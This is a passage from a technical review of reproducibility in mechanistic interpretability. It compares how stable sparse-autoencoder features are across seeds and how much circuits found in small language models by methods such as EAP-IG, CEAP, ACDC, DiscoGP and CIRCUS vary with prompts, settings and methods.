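3. Count how many of the source SAEs contain a match for each kept feature.
4. Fill a new dictionary of 16,384 features with the ones that reappear most often.
5. Train the new SAE briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The share of unstable features in the new dictionary fell as the number of source SAEs grew, and a modest number of sources was enough for stable features to outnumber unstable ones. After training on just 2 million tokens, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. An SAE built from the least recurrent features did worse than a randomly initialized one given the same training.

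Part of the gain in stability follows from the method's design, because it selects features by the same score used to evaluate it. Reconstruction barely worsened, which is more informative. Results on other tests were mixed. The average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but the score on a test of how selectively the features can be used to disrupt a classifier fell from 0.107 to 0.090.

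Pooling also requires a lot of training, since each source SAE in the main experiment was trained on 1 billion tokens. By design, it discards features that appeared in only one run, some of which may be concepts absent from the other runs. Building two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of seeds and comparing them would test repeatability directly.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the features of every SAE they train. Their "naive bagging" averages the reconstructions of eight SAEs trained from different starting weights. This is equivalent to using one SAE that combines all eight dictionaries and divides the coefficients by eight. In boosting, they train the SAEs one after another, each on the error that the earlier ones left. They compare both methods with a single SAE that has as many features as the whole ensemble.

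| Method | Stability, Pythia-160M | Variance explained, Pythia-160M | Stability, Gemma-2-2B | Variance explained, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 0.204 | 98.7% | 0.268 | 94.8% |
| Naive bagging | 0.731 | 92.9% | 0.633 | 97.4% |
| Boosting | 0.680 | 99.8% | 0.583 | 99.5% |

Stability in this table is the average, over features, of the highest cosine with any feature in any of four other runs. This score strongly favors ensembles, because each feature can be matched to a feature in any of 32 other SAEs. A feature with a 5% chance of reappearing in any given SAE has an 81% chance of reappearing in at least one of the 32 ($1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 0.81$). With single SAEs, there would be only four others to match against, and the chance would be 19%. Bagging doesn't change the individual SAEs, so it can't make their features more reproducible.

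The smaller size of each SAE in the ensemble is a more likely explanation for the gap between bagging and the large SAE than the number of candidate features. The number of candidates doesn't explain the gap, because the large SAE's runs offer just as many.

An ensemble takes several times as much training as its base SAE, and bagging fills the dictionary with near-copies, which makes a concept harder to remove. In a test that removed 20 gender-related features from a classifier distinguishing professors from nurses, bagging scored 0.021, the large SAE 0.047, and boosting 0.066. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that some gender information survived bagging's test because more than 20 similar features carried it. The deduplication step in Gerasimov and colleagues' method avoids this problem.

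### Using neurons instead

Using neurons instead of SAE features removes the SAE's random seed as a source of variation. Recent work, including Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, has weakened the objection that neurons mix unrelated meanings. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

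Both findings are about how many meanings a neuron has, not whether two analyses agree. Two analysts who analyze the same network by its neurons will always start from the same list, but they may describe a neuron differently, or select different neurons for a circuit because they used different prompts or thresholds. Retraining the network would also give them new neurons.

Neurons also don't cover the whole network. Most SAE research studies the residual stream, which has no neurons. Brzozowski and Chung point out in their critique of archetypal SAEs that the coordinates in which a program stores residual stream activations are arbitrary.

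### Controls for shared starts and forgiving metrics

Starting every run from the same weights makes agreement easy to produce. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs from the same starting weights on two different text collections, and the dictionaries had a mean matched cosine of about 0.8. Much of this agreement was there before training began, because the later features had barely moved from their starting positions. The score therefore does not by itself show that the features hold up when the data change.

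The best control is to give each run its own random initialization and plot the distance between the runs' dictionaries throughout training, as Brzozowski and Chung did. If the data determine the features, the distance should start high and fall. A method that needs a special initialization should be compared with a plain SAE that has the same initialization. If the initialization comes from clustering, the clustering should also be repeated with a new seed and a new sample of data.

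Lenient metrics need other controls. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* found that in SAEs trained without a weight penalty on images of handwritten digits, 48% of features had a neighbour in another run with a cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict test. Reporting both percentages would prevent most misunderstandings. Subtracting the mean activation removes the galaxy effect, and comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of live features shows whether a method does more than shrink the dictionary. Another useful control is to train SAEs on a network with random weights. Ordinary SAEs agree much less across runs on such a network, so if a method's SAEs agree just as well there, their agreement probably comes from the training recipe.

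None of these controls measures what matched features do in the network. Li's removal test does, but it is slow because it runs the later layers for every pair. A stricter pair of cosine thresholds, 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder, mispredicted the test's result for at most 3.4% of pairs. Comparing what the two features add at the layer itself mispredicted it for at most 1.3%, also without running the later layers.

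## Circuits found from different samples and wordings of the same task

Two analysts who search for circuits on the same task will rarely choose the same prompts. Their circuits may differ because they sampled different examples or worded the task differently. A circuit search, like work on neurons, has no dictionary to learn and no starting weights to vary.

### Score, average and select

Most studies find a circuit by scoring every connection on every prompt, averaging each connection's scores and keeping the connections with the highest averages. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, add that analysts usually keep the smallest set of connections that reaches a chosen level of faithfulness, such as 80%.

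In symbols, the exact activation-patching score of a connection $e$ on a prompt $x$ is

$$s(e; x) = M(x \mid a_e \leftarrow a'_e) - M(x).$$

Here $M$ is the output measure, and $a_e$ and $a'_e$ are the connection's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates this score from a gradient:

$$s_{\text{EAP}}(e; x) = (a'_e - a_e) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}.$$

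The gradient gives the rate at which the output changes as the activation starts to move, and EAP assumes that this rate stays constant throughout the change. EAP scores every connection at once, with two forward passes through the model and one backward pass, but it is less accurate than exact patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two methods and found a fairly weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), with EAP overstating the effects about twofold.

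EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, comes from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. It takes the gradient at several points on a path between the two prompts and averages them. If $x^0$ is the clean input, $x^K$ the corrupted one, and the points between them are evenly spaced, then

$$s_{\text{IG}}(e; x) = (a_e^K - a_e^0) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e}.$$

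With a single step, EAP-IG is the same as EAP. With more steps, it finds more faithful circuits, and it has become the usual method in studies of how circuits vary.

Those studies mostly use the same three tasks:

| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Right continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | "Then, Lisa and Sara went to the garden. Lisa gave a drink to" | The same, but with Sara giving the drink | "Sara" |
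| Subject-verb agreement | "The worker" | "The workers" | A singular verb |
| Greater-than | "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" | The same, but starting in 1101 | Two digits above 42 |

### How much a new sample changes the circuit

When Méloux and colleagues patched connections exactly in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's score had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. Some of this variation is real, because the network relies on a connection more for some prompts than for others. EAP adds further variation, and the standard deviation of its scores often exceeded their mean.

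Averaging over prompts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. With 100 prompts, the standard error of an average is a tenth of the standard deviation, so about 5% of the mean for exact scores and 10% or more for many EAP scores. That would hardly matter if analysts reported the scores. But they report a circuit, and a connection is either in the circuit or out of it. Suppose an analyst keeps the top three of six connections, and a second sample of prompts moves no average by more than 0.03:

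| Connection | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| A | **0.90** | **0.91** |
| B | **0.52** | 0.49 |
| C | **0.51** | 0.48 |
| D | 0.49 | **0.52** |
| E | 0.48 | **0.51** |
| F | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99. But the first circuit contains A, B and C and the second contains A, D and E, so their Jaccard index is only 0.20.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuits found by EAP-IG vary with the prompts in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts were repeated and others left out. They also generated new datasets of the same kind and paraphrased the prompts. The mean Jaccard index between circuits was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for the new datasets and 0.799 for the paraphrases.

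These averages suggest that rewording a task matters less than resampling it. The separate results are less clear:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
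| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject-verb | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The perfect scores for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement come from a circuit with a single edge. Without that row, the bootstrap average falls to 0.50. The paraphrase column has no subject-verb results because Méloux and colleagues generated the subject-verb prompts from a fixed grammar and did not paraphrase them. In the five rows that have all three figures, the column averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

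The overlaps in the bootstrap column are surprisingly low compared with those in the column beside it. The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between fresh samples, so the two columns should be similar if the samples have the same size and source. But the sources differ, since the bootstrap resamples a fixed dataset from earlier work on EAP-IG, while the new datasets come from a prompt generator. On indirect object identification, the bootstrap circuits for Llama-3.2-1B gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. EAP-IG evidently failed to find good circuits from the bootstrap samples in this case, so the low overlap there is mostly between bad circuits.

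Those circuits are also very small. On the original dataset, the EAP-IG circuit for this task had seven edges in each of the two Llama models. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have a Jaccard index of 0.56, so swapping two edges near the cutoff is enough to produce the headline figure.

The Jaccard indices for GPT-2 small also formed several separate clusters, which the average does not show. These clusters suggest that the search switches between a few fairly stable circuits. Méloux and colleagues connect this with non-identifiability and propose describing a distribution over circuits instead of looking for a single true one. An analyst could, for instance, report how often each edge appears across the bootstrap circuits, similar to a reappearance probability for features.

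Many of these circuits would fall short of the paper's tentative reporting standard, a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Under the bootstrap, only GPT-2's single-edge circuit meets it. With new datasets, four of the eight circuits reach 0.8, one of them barely. A fixed threshold penalizes small circuits, so it would probably work better alongside a stated circuit size and a minimum faithfulness.

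### A scoring rule that varies less

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the sampling variance to the way EAP-IG computes its scores. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, which gives every step of the path equal weight. But an activation may move a lot in one step and hardly at all in another. Their method, conductance-based EAP or CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step:

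$$s_{\text{CEAP}}(e; x) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a_e} \cdot (a_e^{k+1} - a_e^k).$$

In an example from their proof, one activation moves by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three steps, with gradients of 1, 0 and 1. The largest movement happens where the gradient is 0, so the activation's true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, or 0.67, which CEAP computes exactly. EAP-IG multiplies the total movement of 1.67 by the average gradient of 0.67, which gives 1.11. A second activation moves by 1 at every step with a gradient of 1/3, and its effect is 1 by either formula. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first activation above the second, although patching the second changes the output more.

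Wu and colleagues prove that when connections' effects on the output simply add up, CEAP always ranks the connections correctly and EAP-IG does not always do so. The effects don't simply add up in a real network, because later layers transform the sum. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect better rankings from CEAP than from EAP-IG in real networks, but doesn't guarantee them.

To measure the gain, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each set, and compared all six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for the three tasks, a range of circuit sizes, and four models: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. CEAP's Jaccard index was about the same as EAP-IG's or higher, and often higher, but they only plot the results and give no average gain. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so CEAP doesn't look stable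 only because it keeps picking the same irrelevant edges.

CEAP can't remove all the variance, because even exact scores differ between prompts. Wu and colleagues also searched for circuits separately for each sentence template. A typical dataset mixes templates, so a new sample also changes the proportion of each. Their explanation of the gain, that EAP-IG is a noisy version of CEAP, is plausible but doesn't follow from the theorem, because the theorem is about ranking connections correctly, and a scoring rule can make the same errors every time.

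### Different templates, different circuits

Wu and colleagues separated the templates because wording strongly affected which circuit they found. They used CEAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts built on 15 sentence structures, then compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

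The studies varied different things, which explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and the paraphrase result of Méloux and colleagues, where the mean Jaccard index was about 0.80.

The paraphrase figure leaves out subject-verb agreement, the task with the nearly disjoint circuits. The templates for that task also differ in more than wording. In "The teachers the parent", the noun that decides the verb is the last word, so the model already has the information it needs at the position where it predicts the verb. In "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to carry that information forward from the second word. The same connections are unlikely to do both. Of the 15 sentence structures, six put the decisive noun last and nine put it earlier, and this may well be what separates the two groups. It would also explain why GPT-2 small needs only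 one edge in the experiment of Méloux and colleagues, where every subject-verb prompt is just "The" and a noun.

A paraphrase of an indirect-object prompt usually changes less than this. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced circuits for the same task with a different method, which needs no corrupted prompts and works backwards from what makes each attention head attend where it does. They also found that the circuits cluster by prompt format. The clusters depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2, and on smaller changes of wording in Pythia-160M. A paraphrase that keeps the names in the same order should therefore barely affect GPT-2's circuit, which is consistent with the 0.89 that Méloux and colleagues found. They did not include Pythia, which would be a harder test.

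Wu and colleagues compared circuits from single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits from whole datasets. If every dataset contains a similar mixture of formats, the averaged circuits can agree well even when the circuits for individual prompts do not.

Rai and colleagues' results fall in between. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter, and used 600 prompts to find a circuit for each variant. They tested whether each circuit stayed faithful on the other variants in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Of 136 pairs of variants, the circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86 and in neither direction for 7.

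| Transfer | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both directions | 43 | 0.54 |
| One direction | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither direction | 7 | 0.45 |

Edge overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit will transfer, since pairs that transfer in both directions overlap no more than pairs that transfer in only one. Overlap and transfer can still be correlated within a single kind of variation. In one task, the model must say which object is in a given box, and the variants differ in the list position of the item being asked about. In Qwen, circuits for neighbouring positions had a Jaccard index of 0.60 to 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. The first-position circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on the eighth-position prompts.

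### When averaging blends two circuits

When a circuit is found by averaging over a dataset that may mix several mechanisms, high faithfulness is no evidence that the circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks, arithmetic and the box task, and running EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The circuit found from arithmetic alone had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit found from the box task alone had 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as each single-task circuit on its own task. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% were only in the arithmetic circuit, and 55% were only in the box circuit.

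To address this, they cluster the prompts by pattern of scores before averaging, then find one circuit per cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses to test, which seems right, since a clustering algorithm will return clusters whether or not the network has distinct mechanisms.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, instead average more. For each prompt, they average the gradients of the model's weights over several paraphrases, which should cancel effects peculiar to one wording. They then look for the main directions these averaged gradients share within each layer, and rank attention heads and MLP weights by their contribution to those directions. The method needs no corrupted prompts, which removes one of the choices that make circuits differ. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the top-ranked heads all belonged to the previously established circuit.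 The method should work well when the model uses the same mechanism for all the paraphrases and they differ only in surface noise. If the model uses different mechanisms for them, averaging risks producing the kind of blend that Rai and colleagues describe.

Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because people can express the task in countless templates, and that an intervention on a known circuit could fail on an untested template. In one example, they applied the circuit for the senators prompt to the prompt about teachers and a parent, and it did not transfer. The full model favoured the right verb form by 0.12 and the prompt's own circuit by 0.07, but the borrowed circuit scored −0.22. They read this as the circuit pushing the model in the opposite direction. It could also mean that the circuit does nothing on this prompt.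 Everything outside a circuit keeps its value from the corrupted prompt, which favours the wrong verb, so an irrelevant circuit would produce a negative number too.

The 15 sentence structures produced only two groups. If new templates mostly fell into existing groups, a short list of circuits might cover nearly all of a task, even if the task has countless templates. Nobody has yet shown how the number of groups grows as templates are added.

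Training a model to use fewer weights might force it to merge its circuits. Wu and colleagues tested this on code models that another group had trained with most weights at zero. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the mean overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 on a task about closing quotation marks, and from 0.36 to 0.45 on one about "else" and "elif". Overlap between the two tasks also rose, so the smaller models may just be reusing the same parts across tasks.

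### Single prompts

The size of the parts also affects how consistent circuits look from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for 1,000 individual prompts in each of six tasks, using five models and keeping the top 10% of parts for each circuit. They then measured the share of each prompt's circuit made up of parts that appear in at least half of the task's circuits. With EAP-IG, the median share was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and whole MLPs, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

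The high figure is less reassuring than it looks because the circuits consisted largely of MLPs that matter for every task. Removing a different task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, so an analyst would choose neurons to learn about a particular task and larger components to get agreement between prompts.

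Faithfulness varies between prompts too, sometimes wildly. Wu and colleagues measure it as a ratio. If $Q$ is the change in the output measure between the corrupted and clean prompts, then

$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \left| 1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}} \right|,$$

and zero is a perfect score. On one subject-verb prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.27, and adding edges sent the score up to about 80. Averaging over prompts was not to blame, because they had found this circuit from that prompt alone.

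Very high unfaithfulness scores come mainly from a small denominator, which is the change in the full model's output. Suppose the full model's output changes by 0.50 on one prompt and the circuit's by 0.45. The circuit misses by 0.05, so its unfaithfulness is 0.05/0.50, or 0.10. On another prompt, the full model's output changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by −0.04. The miss is again 0.05, but the unfaithfulness is 5. Across real prompts, Wu and colleagues found that the worst ratios occurred with the smallest changes in the full model's output, while the raw misses tended to be larger where the output changed more.

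They also found a second cause, which they call selective contribution scaling. When a prompt produces a strong response, most of the extra strength comes from the few most important edges. For example, two strong edges might score 5 and 4 on such a prompt, while ten weak edges score 0.1 each. A circuit of the two strong edges then holds 90% of the total. On a prompt with a weak response, the strong edges might score 0.5 and 0.4 while the weak ones stay at 0.1, and the same circuit holds only 47%. A circuit of fixed size therefore leaves out a larger share of the total on prompts where the denominator is already small.

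Wu and colleagues conclude that these swings are largely harmless, and recommend summing the changes over all prompts before taking the ratio. In the example with misses of 0.05, averaging the two scores gives 2.55, while the ratio of the sums gives 0.20, which describes the circuit more fairly. However, errors in opposite directions cancel in the sums, so a circuit that overshoots by 0.05 on one prompt and undershoots by 0.05 on the next would get a perfect score. The average size of the misses is therefore worth reporting as well.

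## Circuits found by different methods and settings

Two analysts can find different circuits in the same network with the same prompts if they use different search methods. The scoring methods in the previous section rate every connection and keep the highest-rated ones. Other methods remove connections and check whether the network can still do the task.

### Searching by removal

ACDC (Conmy et al., 2023) starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. It replaces one connection's value at a time with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold, ACDC deletes the connection before testing the next.

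Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al., 2024) considers all the connections at once. It gives each one a mask that can switch it off, and trains the masks by gradient descent to switch off as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's. A connection that is off carries a corrupted or average value. DiscoGP (Yu et al., 2025) also trains masks, but a connection that is off carries zero, so the circuit has to do the task without leftover information from another prompt. DiscoGP also rewards circuits whose removal makes the model fail the task. Both methods start the masks at random values and add random noise during training, so the circuit again depends on the seed.

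Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested how the order in which ACDC processes attention heads affects the circuits it finds in GPT-2 small. ACDC goes through the layers in a fixed order, but the heads within a layer work in parallel, and by default it takes them by index number. Chen and colleagues shuffled the heads within each layer and kept the threshold fixed. On indirect object identification, the resulting circuits averaged 353 edges. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them. This is likely because when two edges carry the same information, ACDC can delete whichever it reaches first, and the other then becomes essential.

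Replacing the values of removed edges with zeros instead of corrupted values raised the average circuit size to 2,195 edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that moving ACDC's threshold one step up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three.

The similarity of Edge Pruning circuits across runs depended heavily on the training objective. The original objective trains the circuit to match the model's whole output distribution, and the least similar pair of runs on indirect object identification had a Jaccard index of 0.34. When Chen and colleagues trained circuits only to produce the right answer, the lowest index fell to 0.06, while average accuracy rose slightly, from 97.0% to 98.7%. More circuits seem to satisfy the narrower objective.

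### Two methods on the same model

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov argued that researchers should compare the faithfulness of circuits from different methods rather than rely on overlap alone. The MIB benchmark (Mueller et al., 2025) gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components. EAP-IG had the best average score, and other gradient-based methods scored nearly as well. A later entry to a shared task built on MIB used bootstrapping to choose more faithful edges. Such rankings identify good methods but don't show whether two good methods find the same circuit.

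*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares ACDC and EAP-IG on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some other words, and then A B C, and must continue with D. The table compares circuits with equal numbers of edges.

| Model | Accuracy, ACDC | Accuracy, EAP-IG | Jaccard, two methods | Jaccard, ACDC on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
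| Pythia-160M | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Changing the method lowers overlap by only 0.1 to 0.2 more than drawing new prompts does. But in models above 70M parameters, one of the two circuits being compared usually doesn't work. EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so its top edges may not form a path from input to output. It needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to perform reasonably well. EAP-IG led the MIB benchmark, so a good average rank on a benchmark evidently doesn't guarantee a good small circuit on a new task.

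### Seven settings for one task

Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the EAP family on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The versions differ in how they estimate scores, how they combine scores across prompts and what they substitute for a removed activation. The table gives the results for the greater-than task, including each circuit's overlap with the median circuit, the most central of the seven. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The last column is calculated from the sizes and the Jaccard indices.

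| Estimator | Combined by | Replacement | Error | Edges | Jaccard | Edges shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 23 | 0.417 | 15 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 17 | 0.098 | 4 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 0.20 | 10 | 0.086 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average | 0.19 | 28 | 1.000 | 28 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average by position | 0.41 | 33 | 0.298 | 14 |
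| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 | 16 |
| Gradient at endpoints only | Sum | Corrupted | 0.20 | 16 | 0.419 | 13 |

Six of the seven circuits have an error of 0.19 or 0.20, yet their overlap with the median circuit falls as low as 0.086. Size alone explains some of the differences. The circuit with an overlap of 0.571 is smaller than the median circuit and lies entirely inside it. But most of the edges in the 10-edge and 17-edge circuits are absent from the median circuit.

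The errors may be equal because a circuit of 10 to 23 edges barely affects the output of a model this size, in which case the score mostly reflects the corrupted activations around the circuit. Equal errors would then not show that the circuits are equally good explanations. All five circuits with corrupted replacements also have the same KL divergence from the full model, to two significant figures. The results on indirect object identification make this cause more plausible, since the same five settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges that all failed with an error of 0.69. Comparing the circuits with an empty circuit would show whether this is the cause.

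The settings mattered less in GPT-2 small. On indirect object identification, EAP-IG over inputs returned the same 20 edges whether it used sums or medians, and whether it used corrupted or average values. But EAP-IG over activations found five edges, only one of which was among the 20, with a similar error (0.10, compared with 0.11 for the 20 edges).

Méloux and colleagues also found 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small by varying the data and several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of these circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. Analysts who choose different settings may therefore report different edges, but from a fairly small set.

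### Changing only the thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) keeps even the scores fixed and varies only the pruning thresholds. The method starts from an attribution graph, a diagram of how a network processes a single prompt. Its nodes include learned features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates the network's MLPs. An analyst then prunes the graph with one threshold for nodes and another for edges. Across nine pairs of thresholds, the pruned circuits had a mean Jaccard index of 0.33 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B.

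Parekh chose the pairs to give different circuits. For example, one keeps few nodes but many of their edges, and another does the opposite. Parekh did this because, if every looser setting kept everything that a stricter one did, the edges common to all of them would just be the strictest circuit. Agreement between two analysts with similar habits would probably be higher than 0.33.

Those common edges are what *CIRCUS* reports. With $B$ settings, it gives each edge a stability score

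$$s(e) = \frac{\text{number of settings that keep } e}{B}.$$

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Other edges with a score of at least 0.5 are possible alternatives, and the analyst rejects the rest. The consensus circuit is about 40 times smaller than the union of all the pruned circuits.

The best evidence that the consensus matters to the network comes from activation patching on 20 prompts. Parekh replaced the consensus nodes' values with those from a prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the union. A weaker test gave less clear results. The consensus edges contained more of the graph's total influence than a random set of the same size on only 37 of 50 Gemma prompts.

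All nine circuits come from the same graph and share its transcoder and scores, so an error in either can persist across every setting and end up in the consensus. The stability score also depends on which thresholds the analyst tries. The tests cover short factual prompts, one at a time, in models of 1 to 2 billion parameters.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits that differ. They found one circuit with DiscoGP, then ran it again with an extra term in the training loss, a penalty for reusing edges from the circuit they already had, $R$:

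$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

Here $l_e$ is the trainable parameter for the mask of edge $e$, $\sigma$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows when the new circuit uses edges in $R$.

On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both had 100% accuracy. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. This is about twice the chance level, since two random sets of these sizes would share about $1158 \times 1289 / 32491 \approx 46$ edges, for an index of about 1.9%. Eight other sets of prompts gave similar pairs, with overlaps of 5.1% to 11.0% and accuracies of 91% to 100%.

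Because the method deliberately penalises overlap, the result shows that such pairs exist but doesn't measure how much ordinary runs differ. Without the penalty, circuits from two seeds had an index of 18.5% on indirect object identification and 19.7% to 26.4% on the other sets. The two circuits for indirect object identification had 897 and 971 edges and shared 292, about 11 times as many as expected by chance.

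Chen and colleagues also ran 20 ordinary seeds and found that only 20 of the 6,560 edges that appeared in any circuit appeared in all of them. They see this as evidence against a common core, but requiring an edge to appear in every run is very strict. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each run has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20 ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Counting the edges that appear in most runs would be a fairer test.

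Accuracy here is also a lenient measure. A circuit is correct on a prompt if it gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score about 50%. The circuit doesn't have to reproduce the model's confidence or other predictions.

A more serious doubt is whether GPT-2 uses both circuits. Chen and colleagues argue that both are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over only when the main heads fail. Yet when they removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. If the second circuit were an independent route to the answer, it would be expected to keep working. The 96 shared edges may be crucial, or the network's other remaining edges may interfere with the second circuit. DiscoGP also trains each circuit so that removing it makes the model fail the task, which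 makes the drop harder to interpret.

Mask training can keep or remove each of 32,491 edges, so it might also assemble a circuit that solves the task in a way the intact network never does. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how easily this happens.

### The three-edge circuit

The smallest circuit in the study by Chen and colleagues illustrates this worry. They took 11 edges common to many of their circuits, which together had over 90% accuracy without any other edges, and searched for the smallest subset that still worked. They found a single path of three edges, from the input to the MLP in layer 0, then to one attention head in layer 10, then to the output, with 86.7% accuracy.

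The head receives only its value input, which carries the content it copies, and not the inputs that determine where it attends. It therefore probably averages over all the words in the prompt. In this task, the wrong name appears twice and the right name once, so a head that lowers the score of every name it attends to would usually leave the right name with the higher score. That would be a real property of GPT-2's weights, but it would poorly explain how the full network does the task.

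Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three edges is indispensable. Removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowers it to about 31%. Because the edges form a single path, removing one should disrupt that path as much as removing two, so the edges must also matter through their links with the rest of the network.

When the researchers barred all three edges from the search, DiscoGP found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It did find good circuits after they split the prompts by the order of the names, but the split makes the task easier. With one order the answer is always the first name, and with the other it is always the second, so a circuit no longer needs to work out which name was repeated. The result shows that these easier versions can be solved without the three edges, but not that the original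 task can.

Results from the other methods give some independent support to the claim that circuits are not unique. Shuffling heads changed the circuits ACDC found, and changing only the names in the prompts changed those EAP found, although EAP's circuits performed fairly poorly. Edge Pruning also found different circuits with different seeds. None of these tests penalised overlap, so they are better evidence of what an ordinary analyst would encounter.

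### Different circuits that do the same job

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits with different edges also behave differently. It uses the copying task because the rule is the same for any words. It sorts words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data and adds a control condition that mixes the bands. ACDC found three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70M to 1.4B parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

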